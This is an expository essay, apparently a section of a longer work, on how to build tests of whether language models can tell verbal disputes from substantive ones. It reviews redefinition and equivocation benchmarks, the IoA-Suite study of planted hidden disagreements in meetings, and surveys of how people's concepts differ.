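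The truthmaker account gives the same labels only if the designer also fixes the actual revenue, as with the price of Ana and Ben's lunch. Revenue should be 10 million in the verbal version. In the substantive version with two definitions, it should be either above 11 million or no more than 8 million.

Someone who hasn't seen the plan should then check that the text supports the key. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* gives some idea of how often it might not. Before generating any text for the synthetic questions, the researchers decided whether each term would be a redefined common word, an invented word or a word with its usual meaning. Two models separately checked 20 questions from each of the study's four sets against the sources. Both models supported the stored answer for 18 of the 20 synthetic questions, 13 of the 20 about contracts, 5 of the 20 about a cryptocurrency exchange's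 documentation and 3 of the 20 about Reddit glossaries. Models aren't perfect checkers, but the difference is large and favours deciding the answer before writing the text.

### Shortcuts and controls

A model can get the right labels for the wrong reasons. Suppose a test has 20 verbal and 20 substantive disputes. In every verbal dispute, the speakers have different definitions, discuss the word and agree on the figures. In every substantive dispute, they share a definition, never discuss the word and disagree on the figures. The designer also took the disputes from well-known articles and used each disputed word with only one label. A model could then score 100% with any of the five shortcuts below. The table shows how each would do after the designer added a control against it:

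| Shortcut | Control | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two definitions mean that the dispute is verbal | The substantive disputes have two definitions too | 100% | 100% |
| Talk about the word means that the dispute is verbal | The verbal disputes contain no such talk | 0% | 0% |
| Different figures mean that the dispute is substantive | The verbal disputes contain different figures too | 0% | 0% |
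| Each word has a fixed label | Each word appears once with each label | 50% | 50% |
| Repeat the published answer | The disputed words are invented | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows assume that the model gives each label to half of the words and guesses when it has nothing to remember. Every shortcut now gets 20 of the 40 disputes right, the number expected from tossing a coin. But the first shortcut calls every substantive dispute verbal, and the next two miss every verbal dispute.

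Substantive disputes that look semantic test whether a model calls too many disputes verbal. For instance, in the version where Mira believes 12 and Tom believes 7, they can spend most of their conversation on whether interest counts. Verbal disputes with an irrelevant factual difference test for the opposite error. If Mira believes 10 and Tom believes 9, they disagree about revenue, but both figures are above 8 and below 11. A model that told them to check the sales figures would be pointing to a disagreement that doesn't affect their argument.

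Verbal disputes in which nobody mentions definitions are easy to find in ordinary life. An American says that a hired car runs on gas. A British colleague, who watched the American fill it with petrol, says that it doesn't. The dispute is verbal because they agree about what is in the tank and would agree about the sentence if they both used the same dialect.

In a matched pair, two conversations are nearly identical but have different labels. The designer can give Mira and Tom the same lines twice and change only the figures, from 10 and 10 to 12 and 7. It makes sense to give credit only when the model labels both conversations correctly. A model that always gave disputes about "profit" the same label would get half of the conversations right but none of the pairs, while one that guessed at random would get about a quarter of the pairs. The designer should also vary the amount of interest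 and tax between pairs, or a model could learn that a large gap between the figures means a substantive dispute.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, in *Trick or Neat*, tested whether models can spot ambiguity, using near-copies of ambiguous sentences with the word order changed or words replaced by synonyms. Models did not reliably identify ambiguity when asked directly. But linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) sometimes detected it with more than 90% accuracy. So a model's internal activity can carry information about an ambiguity that its answers don't reflect. The sentences had no opposing speakers, so the test covers noticing two senses but not judging whether a dispute depends on them.

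Invented words help prevent a model from answering from memory. The squirrel, Pluto and the falling tree all appear in published discussions that give the diagnosis, and a model may have read these in training. A test could instead have Mira's department call a year "vellic" if revenue covers costs, and Tom's call it "vellic" only if revenue also covers interest and tax. Invented words also avoid the problem with Guido's "billion", because "vellic" has no established English meaning for a speaker to get wrong.

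### "Bonnet" in two dialects

To diagnose a verbal dispute, a model must connect a meaning with the person who uses it. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* They told the December 2022 version of ChatGPT that it was talking to a student from either Britain or the United States, then gave it 36 words that have different meanings in the two countries and asked for a word associated with each. For "bonnet", the answer "hat" would suggest the American meaning, because a British speaker is more likely to mean part of a car.

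ChatGPT gave associations that fitted the American meaning for 46% of the prompts from the American student, and still did so for 36% of those from the British one. For Vicuna, a smaller open model, the figures were 62% and 33%. The speaker's background clearly made a difference to both models' answers. These models are now very old, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

The design is still useful, although its conversations were not disputes. Each had one speaker, who announced a nationality and said nothing that anyone could contradict. In the argument about the hired car, a model would have to account for both dialects at once and detect that the colleagues agree about the fuel.

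Another of Cai and colleagues' experiments suggests why that could be difficult. After ChatGPT read a sentence that used "post" to mean a job, it gave job-related associations 53% of the time, compared with 33% when it hadn't read one. People show the same effect. In a dispute, this effect could lead a model to read the second speaker's words in the first speaker's sense.

### Equivocation

Equivocation is the use of a word in two senses within one argument, as if it had only one. Tests of equivocation are similar to tests of verbal disputes, except that the shift in meaning occurs in one person's reasoning. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), a collection of Reddit posts that contain logical fallacies, treats equivocation as its own category, separate from taking a figure of speech literally. To label an equivocating post correctly, a model has to notice the two senses but doesn't have to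 compare two people's beliefs.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measured resistance to equivocation instead. They began with factual questions that a model could answer and removed those where a false claim without an argument changed its answer. For each remaining question, they presented up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer and checked after each one whether the model had changed its answer. With equivocation, Llama-3.1-405B avoided the wrong answer in only 29% of cases, although its average over all ten fallacies was 77%. GPT-4 avoided it in 80% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 87%. Size alone didn't help much, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 20% and the 8-billion-parameter one 26%.

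A high score in this test doesn't show that a model noticed the shift in meaning, because it may have already been sure of the answer. A low score is ambiguous too, because the arguments used forged facts as well as true ones, and a model could have believed a forged one. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A test of current models could use the same arguments but ask which word changes meaning, and where.

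### Words with new meanings

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, tested redefined terms with prompts such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π, for which the correct answer is 4. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but in more than half of the series the largest did not. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, found a similar decline with size when they gave physical constants and units new values. The larger models were also more confident in their wrong answers.

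The best models have since largely solved this task. In November 2026, *When Local Definitions Are Missing* reported that GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 items from *Inverse Scaling*, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. Without the redefinitions, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were using the definitions and not just picking the unusual answer.

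In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave three models 30 problems in logic and circuit design. One problem defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under that definition the expression is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct only for the usual meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 got this problem right, but it rejected another problem's definition of a NAND gate and used the standard one. Only seven of the problems tested redefinitions, which is too few to rank the models, and each model got five or six of them right.

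The NAND problem also shows that the right answer can depend on whether the prompt is allowed to set a word's meaning. Thota and colleagues marked Claude wrong for not following the prompt's definition, which is fair if it is. But if Tom tells Mira that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, he may just be wrong about NAND gates, as Guido is about "billion".

A familiar word can also interfere without causing a wrong answer. One prompt in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The control prompt is identical except that a more neutral word, such as "class", replaces "doctor". Gemma-2-2B-Instruct made "forest" about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" with the neutral word, but only about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor". The model would have chosen "forest" either way, so a test that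 counted correct answers would have missed the effect. All 11 of the small open models in the study showed the effect on average.

Even the best models do much less well when nobody gives them the definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* measured this with its synthetic vocabulary:

| Model | Errors on redefined common words | Errors on invented words | Errors on words with their usual meaning |
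|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6-astra | 36.5% | 12.7% | 4.2% |

Invented words were easier than redefined ones, presumably because they had no usual meaning to mislead the model. A test of verbal disputes that used only invented words would prevent memorisation but might therefore overstate models' ability. A better test would include both kinds and report the results separately.

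The models' stated confidence also gave little indication of which answers to distrust. When common words were redefined, DeepSeek V4 Flash stated lower confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one only about 46% of the time, which is roughly chance. Asking it to explain the term in its own words first raised its accuracy on the synthetic questions only from 70% to 71%, while supplying the source's definition raised it to 97%. Likewise, a model prompted to define "profit" will give its own definition, but it needs evidence of what Tom means by the word.

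Small omissions may be especially hard to catch. In Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. All of the models missed 69 of these, and 62 of the 69 had a structural change, such as a missing qualifier. Sometimes a model noticed the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway, and sometimes it supplied the missing part itself. "Before interest and tax" is such a qualifier. A designer could vary the size of the difference between the two definitions to see whether models find only the large differences.

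All of these tests give the model at most one new meaning at a time, but a verbal dispute contains two competing meanings. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 ordered pairs of words. In their illustration, they tell the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across the pairs, such an instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. But adding one ordinary sentence between the instruction and the text to complete, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, reversed the preference. The same sentence had almost no effect without a redefinition.

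This was one fairly old model, and stronger ones may be more consistent. But a verbal dispute has the same structure, in which one speaker explains what a word means and the other then uses it differently. If the later use displaces the earlier definition, the model may lose track of what the first speaker meant. A designer can check for this by running each conversation twice, once with Mira speaking first and once with Tom, since the order doesn't change the correct label.

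## An experiment with planted differences of meaning in meetings

A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it," and the engineer agrees. A week later, the engineer has studied PyTorch, a modern library for building neural networks. But the lead meant the older Torch, which is written for the programming language Lua and which the client's code still uses. Neither was careless, and nothing in their conversation suggested a misunderstanding.

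Liu and colleagues use this example to introduce IoA-Suite (IoA stands for "illusion of alignment"), a set of invented meetings that tests whether models can catch such cases in time. The meetings contain planted differences, many of them differences of meaning, so the correct answers are known. Because the participants think they agree, these are hidden disagreements rather than verbal disputes. *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (Koch, 2025) gives a philosophical account of the same phenomenon. In one of Koch's examples, two prime ministers agree that events in a third country demand "a strong signal", but one means economic benefits and the other means sanctions.

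### Planting the differences

Each meeting began with the title and abstract of a real scholarly publication, which gave the characters something to discuss. GPT-5.4 then invented two characters. Each had a public profile, such as a job and a field of expertise, as well as private goals and assumptions that they would never think to state. In the same step, GPT-5.4 planned two to four differences of meaning between them. For each difference, it wrote down the phrase the two would seem to agree on, what each would mean by it, and why neither would notice.

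GPT-5.4 then wrote the conversation. It gave the characters a private thought at every turn, where they could spell out what they meant, but they were not allowed to do so aloud. GPT-5.4 also graded the participants and the conversations, and the researchers discarded any that still did not get full marks after one rewrite. This left 300 test meetings in six fields, including medicine, law and software engineering, and another 1,200 for training.

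One of the test meetings takes place at a firm whose software flags possible insider trading. Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, discuss complaints from the analysts who review the alerts. They agree on four things and mean something different by each:

| Phrase | What Nina means | What Leo means |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce "redundant output" | Fewer tickets that tell analysts the same story | Fewer repeated links in the underlying graph |
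| Check "the last two weeks" | The two weeks in which the system processed the data | The latest complete two weeks of transactions |
| "Refresh the graph" | Run the existing process again on recent data | Change how the software builds the graph |
| "Handle the dense clusters" | Bundle each cluster into one case for analysts | Change the scoring so that the software stops flagging them |

The rule for constructing verbal disputes is that a careful reader should be able to work out from the conversation what each speaker means. IoA-Suite breaks this rule by design, because its disagreements are meant to stay hidden. Its scores are therefore hard to interpret, since a model may fail on a difference that no reader could have found.

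### Multiple-choice questions

Liu and colleagues tried asking a model directly what Nina and Leo disagree about, but their main method has the model write multiple-choice questions for the participants. The model sees the participants' public profiles and what they said aloud, but not their private thoughts. Each participant then answers alone. If they choose different options, the question may have exposed a hidden disagreement. For the lead and the engineer, a good question would be which code the engineer is going to study, with PyTorch and the Lua version as separate options.

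Gemini 3 Flash played the participants in the experiment. When it answered for Nina, it had her private goals, assumptions and thoughts but only Leo's public profile, and the reverse when it answered for Leo.

Different answers don't always reveal a hidden disagreement, so a second step, the validity filter, checks every question that split the participants. The filter is a model judge, again GPT-5.4, with the answer key. It rejects a question if the split comes from poor wording, if the participants already argued about the point in the meeting, or if an earlier question exposed the same difference. It then tries to match each remaining question to one of the planted differences.

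A question counts as a hit if it passes the filter and matches a planted difference. It counts as a miss if the filter rejects it or if both participants choose the same option. Questions that pass the filter but match no planted difference don't count either way, since a conversation can contain real differences that nobody planted. Precision is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. Recall is the share of planted differences that at least one question hit. The researchers calculated F1 for each of the 300 meetings and averaged the results.

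For Nina and Leo's meeting, a model the researchers had trained for the task wrote five questions. Four were hits, one for each planted difference, and the fifth repeated an earlier one. The model's precision was 80%, its recall 100% and its F1 89%. GPT-5.4 wrote twelve questions and scored zero. Both participants gave the same answer to six of them, three revealed real differences that weren't in the key, and the filter rejected the other three because it classified those differences as already explicit in the meeting.

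Those last three rejections look inconsistent. They concerned "redundant output" and "handle the dense clusters", two differences that the filter had accepted as hidden when the trained model asked about them in the same meeting. If it had treated GPT-5.4's questions the same way, GPT-5.4 would have scored 31% instead of zero. The only other meeting that Liu and colleagues present in detail has the same problem, and accepting one more question there would have raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 25% to 50%, level with the trained model's. Two meetings can't show how common this is, but they are a reason to view small differences between models' scores with some suspicion.

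### Results for the prompted models

The researchers tested nine models without special training. The table shows five of them, with precision, recall and the number of questions for the multiple-choice method:

| Model | F1 when listing disagreements directly | F1 when writing questions | Precision | Recall | Questions per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 44.7% | 57.7% | 5.8 |
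| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 46.5% | 40.4% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 43.6% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.8% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 47.8% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 2.6 |

GPT-5.4 did best with questions, mostly because it asked more and so found more of the planted differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked fewer and was slightly more precise.

All nine models did better when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements, by an average of 13.5 points. One likely reason is that to list the Torch disagreement, a model has to state that the lead and the engineer mean different things, whereas a question can raise the possibility and let the participants settle it. Having models write questions is therefore useful in practice, but good questions don't show that a model could diagnose the disagreement by itself.

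### What the participants keep to themselves

To find out why the scores were so low, Liu and colleagues gave three models some of the information that the participants had kept private. The table shows the F1 scores:

| Information given to the model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and public profiles | 49.5% | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Also the private thoughts | 74.1% | 75.4% | 50.9% |
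| Also the private goals and assumptions | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.8% |
| All of these | 84.4% | 82.1% | 76.4% |

The third row doesn't include the private thoughts. Given all the material, Qwen3-8B, a small model, easily beat GPT-5.4, which had only the public transcript. The private material often includes an explicit statement of what a participant means, so the task becomes much closer to comparing two written definitions, most of which even the small model could do.

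The researchers conclude that finding hidden disagreements is mainly a problem of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. The scores also fit another explanation, which is that some transcripts don't contain the information needed to find the disagreement. In the second detailed example, a researcher and a product strategist agree to start an "internal pilot" of an investment model. The researcher means a simulated portfolio and the strategist means one with real money. Liu and colleagues say the transcript offers no evidence either way. A model could still guess that "pilot" is worth asking about, and GPT-5.4 did, but both simulated participants chose the same option.

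The study didn't test how well people can write questions from the same transcripts, so the 49.5% score doesn't show how close the models came to the practical limit. If people also scored about 50%, the models would be close to that limit, but if people scored 80%, the models would be missing clues that people can use.

### Searching for ambiguous words

A simpler approach is to look for words with several meanings and ask the participants about those. The researchers tried a crude version, using WordNet, an electronic dictionary, to find the four phrases in each meeting with the most listed senses. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions about them and scored 2.2%. GPT-5.4 also did badly when it picked out the ambiguous expressions itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well when it picked them out first as when it wrote questions directly.

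The two models were about equally good at finding the right expressions. GPT-5.4's choices overlapped with the planted ones 44% of the time, and Gemini's 50%. The models differed more in the answer options they wrote. GPT-5.4 often listed general senses of a word, and both participants' meanings fell under the same one. In the Torch example, this would be like asking whether "Torch" means a piece of software or a source of light. The lead and the engineer would both choose software, so the question wouldn't reveal that they meant different things. Gemini more often wrote options that separated what the two participants might mean.

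A question about a well-chosen phrase can still be useless. One of GPT-5.4's questions to Nina and Leo was what would change when they "refresh the graph". The first option, using newer data with the same logic, was close to Nina's meaning, and the second, changing the logic, was close to Leo's. But Nina and Leo each chose the third option, which was to do both.

### The trained model

The trained model, IoA-Prober-8B, is based on Qwen3-8B. The researchers first trained it to imitate GPT-5.4's successful questions from 300 training meetings. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several sets of questions for a meeting and was trained towards the sets with higher F1 scores. Together, the two stages raised its F1 on the test from 28.0% to 51.8%. The best version without reinforcement learning reached 38.1%, and the model trained without the imitation stage reached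 31.3%.

The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but matching a much larger model is still impressive. Training taught it to ask about more of the right things. The original Qwen3-8B had never asked about 46% of the planted differences that it missed and the trained model found. For the rest, it had asked about the right thing, but its question didn't reveal the difference.

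The reward came from almost the same simulated participants and filter as the test score, so the model may partly have learned what that filter accepts. But it also did well in a study of 18 real meetings, where the participants themselves judged the questions.

The questions also helped teams of AI agents. In HiddenBench, a test in which each agent holds a different piece of the information needed to solve a problem, teams of Qwen3-8B agents solved 16 of 65 problems after an ordinary discussion. When the trained model wrote questions and the agents discussed any they answered differently, the teams solved 23. With questions from the untrained Qwen3-8B, they had nearly as much extra discussion but solved only 18, so the improvement seems to come more from better questions than from more discussion.

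### Results by type of disagreement

Liu and colleagues sorted the planted differences into six types, with 0.2% left over. The last three columns show each model's recall:

| Type | What the participants differ about | Share of planted differences | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means | 24.2% | 61.5% | 49.1% | 25.8% |
| Referential | Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 35.8% | 37.4% | 16.3% |
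| Criterial | The standard for meeting a shared goal | 23.3% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 24.3% |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 18.2% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 26.1% |
| Presuppositional | Background that only one of them takes for granted | 4.8% | 51.7% | 56.9% | 17.2% |
| Procedural | How to carry out a plan | 13.3% | 58.8% | 58.1% | 23.8% |

Definitional differences, the kind closest to those in verbal disputes, make up less than a quarter of the total. The researchers take this as evidence that hidden disagreement is mostly not about ambiguous words. But they required each meeting to have at least one definitional difference, and the 60 meetings that human annotators checked had four planted differences on average. The requirement would therefore produce a share of about a quarter, so the share is little evidence of how often people's definitions differ.

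The categories are also narrower than "difference of meaning" in Chalmers's sense. Ana and Ben's different price limits for a "cheap" café would probably count as a criterial difference here. If definitional, referential and criterial differences can all lead to verbal disputes, the relevant share is 63%.

GPT-5.4 found definitional differences about as often as most other types. It found considerably more of them than the trained model, although the trained model scored higher overall. Someone choosing between the two for verbal disputes should probably look at this row before the average.

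### Weaknesses in the design

GPT-5.4 wrote the meetings, graded them and judged the questions, so there is good reason to worry that bias helped it come first among the prompted models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own answers higher than other models ranked the same answers. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of a model's writing style, and their preference for their own work disappeared when they didn't know whose work it was. This is only partly reassuring, because the questions in IoA-Suite do have a style.

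GPT-5.4 seems to have overrated its own dialogues. A conversation was kept only if GPT-5.4 gave it 3 out of 3 for how well it hid the disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro later gave the test set an average of 2.66, and two doctoral students who checked 60 of the conversations gave them an average of 2.45. A score of 2 means a careful listener might have stopped to ask for clarification, so some disagreements were less hidden than intended.

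It is less clear that GPT-5.4 favoured its own questions. Gemini 3 Flash decided whether the participants gave different answers, and the inconsistent verdicts in the two detailed examples went against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have gained a larger advantage by planting the differences itself, since the misunderstandings it finds plausible in a transcript are likely to resemble the ones it would have invented. Running the test on meetings written by a different company's model would show how much this matters.

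The simulated participants are another weakness. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash the same question five times, it chose its most common answer about 97% of the time, but this only shows that the simulation is stable. Real people may not decide what they meant by "the last two weeks" until someone asks, or may realise from the options that there is a problem. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found a large discrepancy when it repeated an experiment on writing preferences with people in place of GPT-4o. That experiment used a different task and an older model, but it is a reason to check simulated answers against human ones.

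The models tested in IoA-Suite are also no longer the strongest. Liu and colleagues argue that general improvements in reasoning are unlikely to solve the problem, because the best open and closed models scored within seven points of each other. This is weak evidence, since Qwen3-8B scored more than 20 points below GPT-5.4, and stronger models could well score higher still. *Beyond Belief Nesting* tested newer models on different theory-of-mind questions in September 2026. With step-by-step prompting but without extended thinking, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both answered about 59% correctly, and a specialised method raised this to about 71%. Theory of mind was evidently still difficult for newer models in that setting, but these results don't show how they would score on IoA-Suite.

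### From false agreement to false disagreement

The most important limit here is that the disagreements in IoA-Suite are hidden by apparent agreement, which is the reverse of a verbal dispute. The same difference of meaning can cause both. Suppose that after the wasted week the lead says, "You didn't learn Torch," and the engineer replies, "Yes, I did." Both know that the engineer studied PyTorch and never opened the Lua code, so they agree about what happened. They are having a verbal dispute because of the same two senses of "Torch" that made them seem to agree a week earlier.

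Koch argues that wrongly thinking you agree with someone has different consequences from wrongly thinking you disagree. Suppose Susan suggests meeting "biweekly", meaning every other week, and Fred agrees, thinking she means twice a week. Since they think they agree, they have no reason to keep talking. Fred books the rooms, and they discover the problem when Susan doesn't turn up. If Fred had wrongly thought that they disagreed, he would have argued for a different schedule, and they would have had a good chance of finding the misunderstanding as they talked.

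Verbal disputes should therefore give a model more evidence that speakers mean different things. The contradiction shows where to look, and the speakers often explain what they mean as they argue. I expect a model to notice two senses of "Torch" more easily in the quarrel than in the original instruction, so IoA-Suite may understate how well models detect verbal disputes.

But IoA-Suite can't show whether a model would then make the right judgement. Every meeting contains planted disagreements, so it gives no false positive rate for meetings where people really agree. The validity filter also rejects questions about anything the participants argued over, so the test would exclude the Torch quarrel.

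The question method would also need to change. In a verbal dispute, some of the most useful questions get the same answer from both parties. If the lead and the engineer are asked separately what the engineer studied and both choose "PyTorch only", that is evidence that they agree about the facts, but IoA-Suite would count the question as a miss. Matching answers are also weaker evidence than different ones, because badly written options can produce them, as when Nina and Leo both chose "both". A model would need to ask several good questions that avoid the disputed word before concluding that nothing else was in dispute.

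Two of the findings should carry over to verbal disputes. Picking out an ambiguous word will not be enough if the model can't work out which senses the speakers have in mind. And models will probably do much better when they have good evidence of what each speaker believes and means. The F1 scores, the ranking of the models and the benefit of training all need a new test. The trained model was rewarded for finding questions that split people, so it was not trained to recognise when they agree.

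A new test could reuse the planted differences by adding, for each one, a later conversation in which the same two people contradict each other but agree about the facts, as in the Torch quarrel. A matching conversation would differ only in that they disagree about the facts. For example, the lead believes that the engineer studied neither version of Torch, and the engineer claims to have studied both. They still use "Torch" in two senses, but they would disagree under either one, so a model that called this dispute verbal would be over-diagnosing.

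## Differences of meaning in surveys and recorded conversation

GPT-5.4 invented the misunderstandings between Nina and Leo, so the correct answers were known from the start. But invented misunderstandings may not resemble the ones real people have. Psychologists have used surveys to measure how much people's concepts of ordinary things differ, and linguists have collected conversations in which speakers stop to discuss what a word means. These surveys and conversations could help test whether a model can find a verbal dispute, although neither group set out to study such disputes.

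### How many concepts of a penguin there are

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, compared people's concepts without asking for definitions. They recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave about half of them questions about animals and the rest questions about politicians. Each person got one target and chose which of two others was more similar to it, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. With ten animals in the set, there are 36 such pairs for each target. The researchers asked about every pair twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time, so they were not clicking at random.

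The researchers then sorted the roughly 90 people who had judged each target into groups with similar answers. They didn't fix the number of groups beforehand. Their statistical model favours a grouping if it has few groups and if the people in each group answered alike. Before the answers come in, the probability of dividing *n* people into *k* groups of sizes *x*₁ to *x*ₖ is

(*x*₁ − 1)! × … × (*x*ₖ − 1)! / *n*!

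For three people, this gives a probability of 1/3 to a single group, 1/6 to three separate groups, and 1/6 to each of the three ways of leaving one person out. The model assumes that two people in the same group would match on about 88% of their answers, which is how often people matched their own answers. A grouping that puts people with very different answers together is therefore improbable, even if it is simple.

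The researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The formula alone gives an average of about five groups for 90 people, so the low end of the range is not strong evidence of variety. But they found similar ranges when they treated every grouping as equally likely at the start, which suggests that the higher counts come from the answers.

A sample of 90 people will miss rare concepts, just as a sample of animals from a forest will miss rare species. Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how many are missing. The main part of it adds this to the number of groups observed:

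((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If many groups have only one member, there are probably other groups that nobody in the sample belongs to. For example, if 90 people formed ten groups, of which four had one member and two had two, the estimate would be about 14. The researchers conclude that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants.

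They repeated the exercise with another 1,000 people, this time asking whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of groups was again 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

The number of variants doesn't show how often two people differ, because almost everyone could share one variant while a few people hold the rest. The probability that two random people share a variant is more useful. Marti and colleagues put it at about 14 to 70% for the animals and 13 to 33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* (2023), Celeste Kidd, the senior researcher, gives a figure of around 12% for penguins, which is what about eight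 equally common concepts of a penguin would produce. This is slightly below the published range for animals, so penguins are an extreme case.

The researchers also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% for different words, but these figures are hard to interpret. They can't be the share of all pairs of people who gave the same answer. If 90 people choose between two options, at least 49% of the pairs must match, even when opinion is evenly split, and the lowest reported figure is below that.

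Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They usually guessed about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Accidental clicks may explain some of the overestimates, because someone who clicks on the wrong animal by accident will still expect most people to agree. If accidental clicks caused all the inconsistent answers, they made up about 6% of answers. But people also overestimated agreement on questions where opinion was evenly divided, and accidental clicks are a poor explanation for that. A test designer therefore can't find out whether two people share a concept by asking them whether they do.

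Studies using other methods have also found that word meanings differ between individuals. *Centroid analysis* (2026) describes research by Johns on the writing of 500 Reddit users, which found that the meanings of words varied from person to person, and for the same person from one topic to another. Wang and Bi found differences between individuals using brain scans and judgements of how closely words are related. These studies support the general conclusion, but they didn't repeat the experiment with animals and politicians, so they don't confirm the estimate of 10 to 30 variants or the 12% for penguins.

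### Different meanings or different beliefs

It doesn't follow that most people who talk about penguins are having verbal disputes. Kidd told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they haven't lifted one. Suppose Ines says that penguins are heavy and Karl says that they aren't. Ines may believe that a penguin weighs 30 kilos, while Karl has read that birds have light skeletons and believes that it weighs three. This is a substantive dispute, which they could settle by weighing a penguin. Or both may believe that a penguin weighs ten kilos but have different standards for "heavy". Their dispute would then be verbal, but it would be about the meaning of "heavy", not "penguin".

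Ines and Karl would give the same survey answers in both cases. Marti and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that people who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting may just differ over what "interesting" means.

The similarity questions are also hard to interpret. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both swim. Two people can know both facts and still choose different animals, because the question doesn't specify which kind of similarity counts.

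The results for politicians are probably the best evidence that the survey measures more than meaning. "Joe Biden" refers to the same man for every participant. If answers depended only on who or what a word refers to, the answers about politicians should have varied very little, but they varied more than the answers about animals. The obvious explanation is that people have different opinions of politicians.

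Marti and colleagues reply that, on some theories of concepts, what "Trump" means to someone depends on the features that person associates with Trump, so a difference of opinion can also be a difference of meaning. But this is a poor basis for labelling disputes, because people with different concepts can still have a substantive dispute, as in the argument about whether kangaroos are marsupials. An answer key that labelled such a dispute verbal would reward models for over-diagnosis.

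The boundary between meaning and belief is not always sharp. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) discusses the view that differences in expertise can become differences in what people know about a word. An ornithologist and a child both use "penguin" for penguins, but the ornithologist can draw many more conclusions from hearing that something is a penguin. For most disputes, it is enough to ask whether the two speakers would apply the word to the same things if they agreed on the facts.

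An earlier experiment comes closer to testing this. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) gave 104 people short descriptions of borderline cases and asked which of two opposite words applied. For example, participants chose whether "A 17-year-old" was an "adult" or a "child", whether dusk was day or night, and whether killing a murderer was justice or injustice. The researchers estimated about five concepts for each of the 20 words. The exact number is uncertain, because their starting assumptions alone would give an average of four to five groups for a sample this size. Participants again overestimated how many others would agree with them.

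When two people know that someone is 17 but disagree about whether to say "adult", they can hardly be disagreeing about the person's age. But some of the other descriptions leave out important facts. One is about whether home schooling in the United States is education or ignorance, and the answer surely depends on how well people think parents teach. Questions written for an answer key should use cases like the 17-year-old and avoid cases like home schooling.

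### An answer key from real people's meanings

A designer could use such a survey to create disputes between real people whose meanings are known in advance:

1. Ask a large group of people whether a word applies to a series of fully described cases.
2. Pair people who draw the line in different places.
3. Tell each of them about a new case, and choose the facts so that they will disagree about whether the word applies.
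4. Check privately what each believes about the case, and then record their argument.

Suppose the survey shows that Rosa calls people adults from the age of 16 and Emil only from 18. The designer tells both that a 17-year-old broke into a shop, and asks them to discuss whether the burglar was an adult. If they argue, the dispute is verbal. To get a substantive dispute, the designer can instead tell Rosa that the burglar was 19 and Emil that he was 15. The designer calculates the labels in the same way as for Mira and Tom's argument about profit, but real people supply the definitions and the conversation.

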